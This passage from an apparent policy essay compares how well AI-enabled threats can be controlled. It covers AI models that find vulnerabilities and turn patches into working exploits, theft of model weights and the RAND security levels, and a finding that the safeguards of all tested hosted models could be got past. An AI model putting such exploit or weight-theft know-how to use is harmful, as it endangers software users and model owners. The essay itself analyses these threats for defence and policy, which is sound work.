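| Attackers must appear in person and risk capture | no | partly |
| One accountable owner with a large budget per target | no | partly |
| Slow change in attack methods | no | no |
| Few legitimate users to inconvenience | no | no |
| Failures are seen and repaired | partly | partly |
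| Complete inventory | no | no |
| Limits on what one authorized person can do alone | no | yes |

Synthetic DNA has none of the features in full, and its scores are closest to those of container inspection. Mandatory screening would improve the chokepoint, and NIST's planned mock attacks would make failures easier to see. Edison and colleagues also propose that researchers register before buying DNA from the most dangerous viruses, so that suppliers could immediately confirm that a buyer was authorized. That would address the weakest part of verification, but an approved researcher with bad intentions would still pass, and there is no equivalent of the two-person rule to stop them.

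Training is easier to control than pathogens are, mainly because it takes a large organization, a visible site and chips from very few makers. One employee cannot secretly run 100,000 chips for months. But a government could rely on these features less each year, because training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer and fewer chips. If the requirement falls from 100,000 chips to 1,600 in four years, most of the "yes" and "partly" entries in the third column will become "no" for any given level of ability, even if every control works as planned.

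## AI-enabled threats that are wholly digital: intrusions and copied models

A hacker can break into a hospital's computers from another continent, without a laboratory or a data center, and a thief can take an AI model by copying a file. The table scores these two threats on the same features as synthetic DNA and AI training. The second column covers break-ins to computer systems in general, and the third the theft of model weights that a company keeps private. As before, the entries are judgments.

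| Feature | Intrusion into computers | Theft of private model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few targets | no | partly |
| A chokepoint the defender controls | partly | partly |
| Cheap and accurate verification | partly | partly |
| Attackers must appear in person and risk capture | no | no |
| One accountable owner with a large budget per target | no | yes |
| Slow change in attack methods | no | no |
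| Few legitimate users to inconvenience | no | partly |
| Failures are seen and repaired | partly | no |
| Complete inventory | no | partly |
| Limits on what one authorized person can do alone | no | partly |

### Why intrusion is hard to stop

Almost every organization has computers that strangers can reach over the internet. Schools and water companies have to defend theirs against people in other countries. Lohn notes that criminals often live in countries whose governments protect them from their foreign victims.

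These attackers lose very little when an attempt fails, because a program can start again on another target, whereas a hijacker who fails at the cockpit door goes to prison. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One full-length attempt with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $1.19. At that price, $1,000 pays for about 840 attempts. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, there would be a 98.5% chance that at least one succeeded. However, V4-Pro did not get far in this test, and real networks have defenders, which the simulation lacked.

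Many attackers get in through vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let someone do what its owner forbids. The software's maker can remove a vulnerability with a small update called a patch, but every customer then has to install it. Many customers take weeks, because a patch can break other things and they have to test it first.

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Information Security Buzz reports that vulnerabilities accounted for 31% and stolen passwords for 13%. It also reports that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those attackers already use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose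 from 32 days to 43.

The number of listed vulnerabilities had grown by half in the same year. If organizations fixed 38 of every 100 in the first year and 39 of every 150 in the second, they did about as much patching as before but had more to patch. Verizon's researchers blamed this backlog more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Their data end before the largest jump in AI hacking skill.

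### AI that finds vulnerabilities

That jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. At first, Anthropic gave it only to organizations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

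Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and the engineers' better methods of steering them and filtering the results.

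Public counts rose too. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that major organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total for all software passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the figure for all of 2025. These counts measure how many vulnerabilities people find and report, so a rise can mean that software is becoming safer.

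Some experts doubt that Mythos is special. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it finds vulnerabilities better than other models and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details that would let outsiders check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen public tests and concluded that the model was a major advance. Both may be right, because those tests mostly measure how well a model builds exploits (programs or web pages that use a vulnerability to attack) rather than how well it finds vulnerabilities.

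Criminals also use AI for this. In 2026 Google for the first time identified an attacker who it believes used AI to develop his exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that he planned to use the exploit widely and that the company may have stopped him by discovering it first. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

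### Why fixing is slower than finding

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often run by volunteers. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects, which had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

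The early figure partly reflected timing, since projects normally get 90 days to fix a problem before it becomes public. But three months later, progress was still slow. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still under 2% of the findings. More than nine in ten findings had not yet reached the people who could fix them, because humans have to review each one first.

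That percentage overstates the danger, since many of the findings are minor or wrong. Of the vulnerabilities that both the model and the project's maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Eighteen vulnerabilities had already been fixed by the time Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, were finding the same ones.

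Companies patch their own code faster because they can decide what to change, whereas an outsider who reports a problem to a volunteer has to persuade the volunteer and then wait. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos.

Patching everything quickly takes many workers and may cause outages. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work through the vulnerabilities Mythos found. Hendrix and Faler see a series of November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American agencies as a sign that hurried patches are breaking things. The outages alone are weak evidence of this, because large computer systems also fail for other reasons.

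### When a patch gives the vulnerability away

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw a patch fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. This used to take an expert considerable time. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos, working alone, built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches and eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on security at AI companies, puts the time from the discovery of a vulnerability to a confirmed exploit at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. Verizon's median time to patch was 43 days.

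GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, can now do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested it on six versions of Firefox. Mozilla had published the code for its next fixes but had not yet sent them to users. For each version, the model built a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. It needed at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing each time, although the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and early trials.

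All six attempts succeeded, but they were not independent, because several relied on the same unpublished second vulnerability. If they had been independent, the true success rate would be at least 61%, with 95% confidence. Mozilla had spent months searching Firefox with a stronger model, so it had either missed the shared vulnerability or introduced it later. Mozilla fixed it in October after the researchers reported it. A similar effort against Google's Chrome, which also cost about $100,000, failed.

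One exploit works on everyone who has the same version of the software, which makes this a common-cause failure. Firefox has about 200 million users. If one in 10,000 visited a page containing the exploit, an attacker would reach 20,000 people for about five cents each. Lohn mentions that estimates of the cost of offensive operations have differed by a factor of a million, so a measured price is useful even if it covers only the computing.

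Ament and colleagues want developers to keep fixes private until release and to release them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update every week. Browsers are an easy case because they install their own updates and one company controls each of them. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for years on software that its owner is afraid to update.

### Software that a computer has proved correct

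Defenders who fix mistakes still do not know whether others remain, so they would be much better off if their software could not contain certain mistakes at all. Many serious vulnerabilities arise in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were of this kind. Rust and other memory-safe languages rule out nearly all of them, mostly by rejecting the faulty program before it can run.

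Google has written much of its new Android code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though most of the old code remained in use. In 2025 Google reported one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. People have had longer to find mistakes in the older code, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

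Formal verification can rule out other mistakes as well. Programmers write a specification, an exact description of what the program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the program does it for every possible input. Writing the proof is hard, but a fairly small program called a proof checker can check every step automatically, so a customer could verify a program almost as easily as a cashier verifies a banknote.

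The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system's kernel, the core that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia finished proving that its 8,700 lines of C matched the kernel's specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C.

Verified software has done well under attack. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had hackers attack an unmanned helicopter whose computers used seL4. The hackers started with control of one part of the system but failed to take over the rest in six weeks. Researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the machine. They found more than 325 bugs in various compilers, but six processor-years of testing found no incorrect translations in the verified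 parts of one called CompCert. Unlike a record without breaches, this result is based on a known and very large number of attempts.

Most software is far bigger than seL4. Linux, the kernel that runs most servers, has around 40 million lines. At half a day per line, a proof would take about 92,000 person-years. The programmer Martin Kleppmann predicted in 2025 that AI would make verification common by writing the proofs. Mistakes by the AI do little harm here, because the checker rejects any wrong proof.

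There is some evidence for his prediction. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues tested models on thousands of small problems that required both a program and a proof that it met a given specification. Models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny (a language designed to make such proofs easy), 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. On a related test in Dafny, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a great deal since then. If they cut the labor a hundredfold, a proof for something the size of Linux would take about 920 person-years, which a large company could afford. But it is hard to extrapolate from small problems, because the parts of a large program depend on one another and someone has to write a specification for all of them.

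A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they don't cover what an attacker can learn by timing the processor. Firefox has used verified code for the elliptic curve Curve25519 since 2017. The proof shows that the code calculates the curve correctly, but this would help little if the mathematics turned out to be weak. An attacker can also get into a fully verified system by calling an employee, posing as the help desk, and getting his password.

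Even so, verification is the best reason to think that defenders could eventually win. It would change "partly" to "yes" in the third row of the table, and it would remove the attacker's advantage from repeated attempts, because no number of attempts can exploit a vulnerability that does not exist. But the transition would take years, and most of the world would still be running old, unverified code during that time.

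### Why a weights file is unlike a warhead

Private model weights may be harder to guard than warheads, even though they have a single owner with a very large budget. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company can't discover the theft by checking whether anything is missing, as a custodian can by counting warheads. It has to find traces of the theft in its records of network traffic, and a skilled intruder will try not to leave any.

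The owner also cannot get a leaked or stolen copy back. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Some nuclear weapons have devices that disable them after a theft, but nothing comparable works on a stolen file. Encrypting the stored file helps because the thief then also needs the key, but the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

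Because model files are large, defenders can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A model of 600 gigabytes takes 80 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 69 days if the company limits outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes per second. The limit inconveniences few people because a model's written answers are small. Like the fences around a weapons store, it delays a thief, which helps only if someone responds to the alarm. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic already restricts outgoing traffic, though it does so through the network rather than through the special hardware that a stricter standard would require.

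### How well AI companies guard their weights

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It also identifies 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the study.

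| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The best state-level hackers in their top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, with a few measures from SL4. *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, says most of them are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates. If either is right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model. The industry is still working out what SL5 would involve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

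The security levels are defined by the kinds of attacker a system can stop, and they do not specify a success rate. SL3 means a system can "likely" stop a crime syndicate, so a defense that stopped 90% of a syndicate's attempts might qualify. That is far below the standard for nuclear custody, although a stolen model may be much less dangerous than a stolen bomb.

Recent lapses suggest that basic precautions still fail. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release of Mythos, an unauthorized group reached the model through access meant for a contractor. The group used the model but is not reported to have copied its weights. Anthropic had also revealed the model's existence early through a misconfigured website, and it accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of its technology.

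A rival who learns how a company built its model may not need to steal the weights. RAND finds this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it exists in documents, conversations and people's memories and cannot be kept on one secure server. Rivals can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, which any paying customer can collect.

### Openly released models follow within months

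Even if a company guarded its weights perfectly, other developers would soon reach the same ability, and some would publish their weights. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models matched the hacking skills of private models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability at four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the result from private tests may be more accurate. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, an open model from China, was far behind the leading American models at building exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide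 margin*.

The private version of a model gives its developer some control over misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found weaknesses in the safeguards of every hosted system it tested, though some safeguards had become much harder to get past. The developer of a published model cannot monitor or ban its users.

Keeping model weights secure may therefore delay most people's access to a dangerous ability by half a year or so. By contrast, states have kept custody of nuclear weapons for 81 years, and none publishes working warheads for others to copy.

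### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this period the "adaptation buffer". While only a few companies have an ability, everyone else can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She thinks a government could still monitor the most advanced models, because few companies have enough chips to train them. She objects to keeping a given ability out of circulation indefinitely. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

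She proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers could delay open releases of models with new and dangerous abilities, and researchers could get better at forecasting those abilities so that preparation starts earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controls on developers become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also reduce the harm a given ability can do once it has spread.

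The events of 2026 were a fairly direct test of how long a buffer defenders get. Anthropic announced Mythos in early April and gave it to defenders first. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities to Mythos, which would make the buffer about five months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates GLM-5.3 level with private models from early 2026, before Mythos, so by his measure the buffer had not quite run out.

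Defenders used the time unevenly. Mozilla did more than a year's worth of security fixes in a month, while open-source projects had fixed under 2% of what Mythos had found in their code. Even Mozilla was not safe when the buffer ended, and GLM-5.3 defeated six versions of Firefox in September and October. The earlier repairs still helped, because each attack needed at least one fresh vulnerability and attackers would otherwise have had many more to choose from.

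Toner accepts that her strategy may fail. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone could find a way to make public models much better at hacking. Critics who favor stricter controls can add that five months is too short for many defenses. A browser maker can replace its software in a week, but a water company or a vaccine developer may need years. If an attack takes far fewer resources than any defense against it, more time to prepare does not help much, and indefinite control may look like the only choice, even though it restricts freedom.

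Other critics think the danger is smaller than either side assumes. Most software has had serious vulnerabilities for decades, but attackers have done far less harm with them than they could have. Perhaps few people want to do enormous damage, as the record of attacks on airliners also suggests. This argument is stronger for sabotage than for theft and extortion, which many people already attempt for money.

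Part of the dispute is about wording. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she also supports. She and they differ more over what should happen when the delay ends. She wants governments and companies to start preparing as soon as an ability appears in a private model, and she thinks private models could already help novices make known pathogens at the time she wrote.
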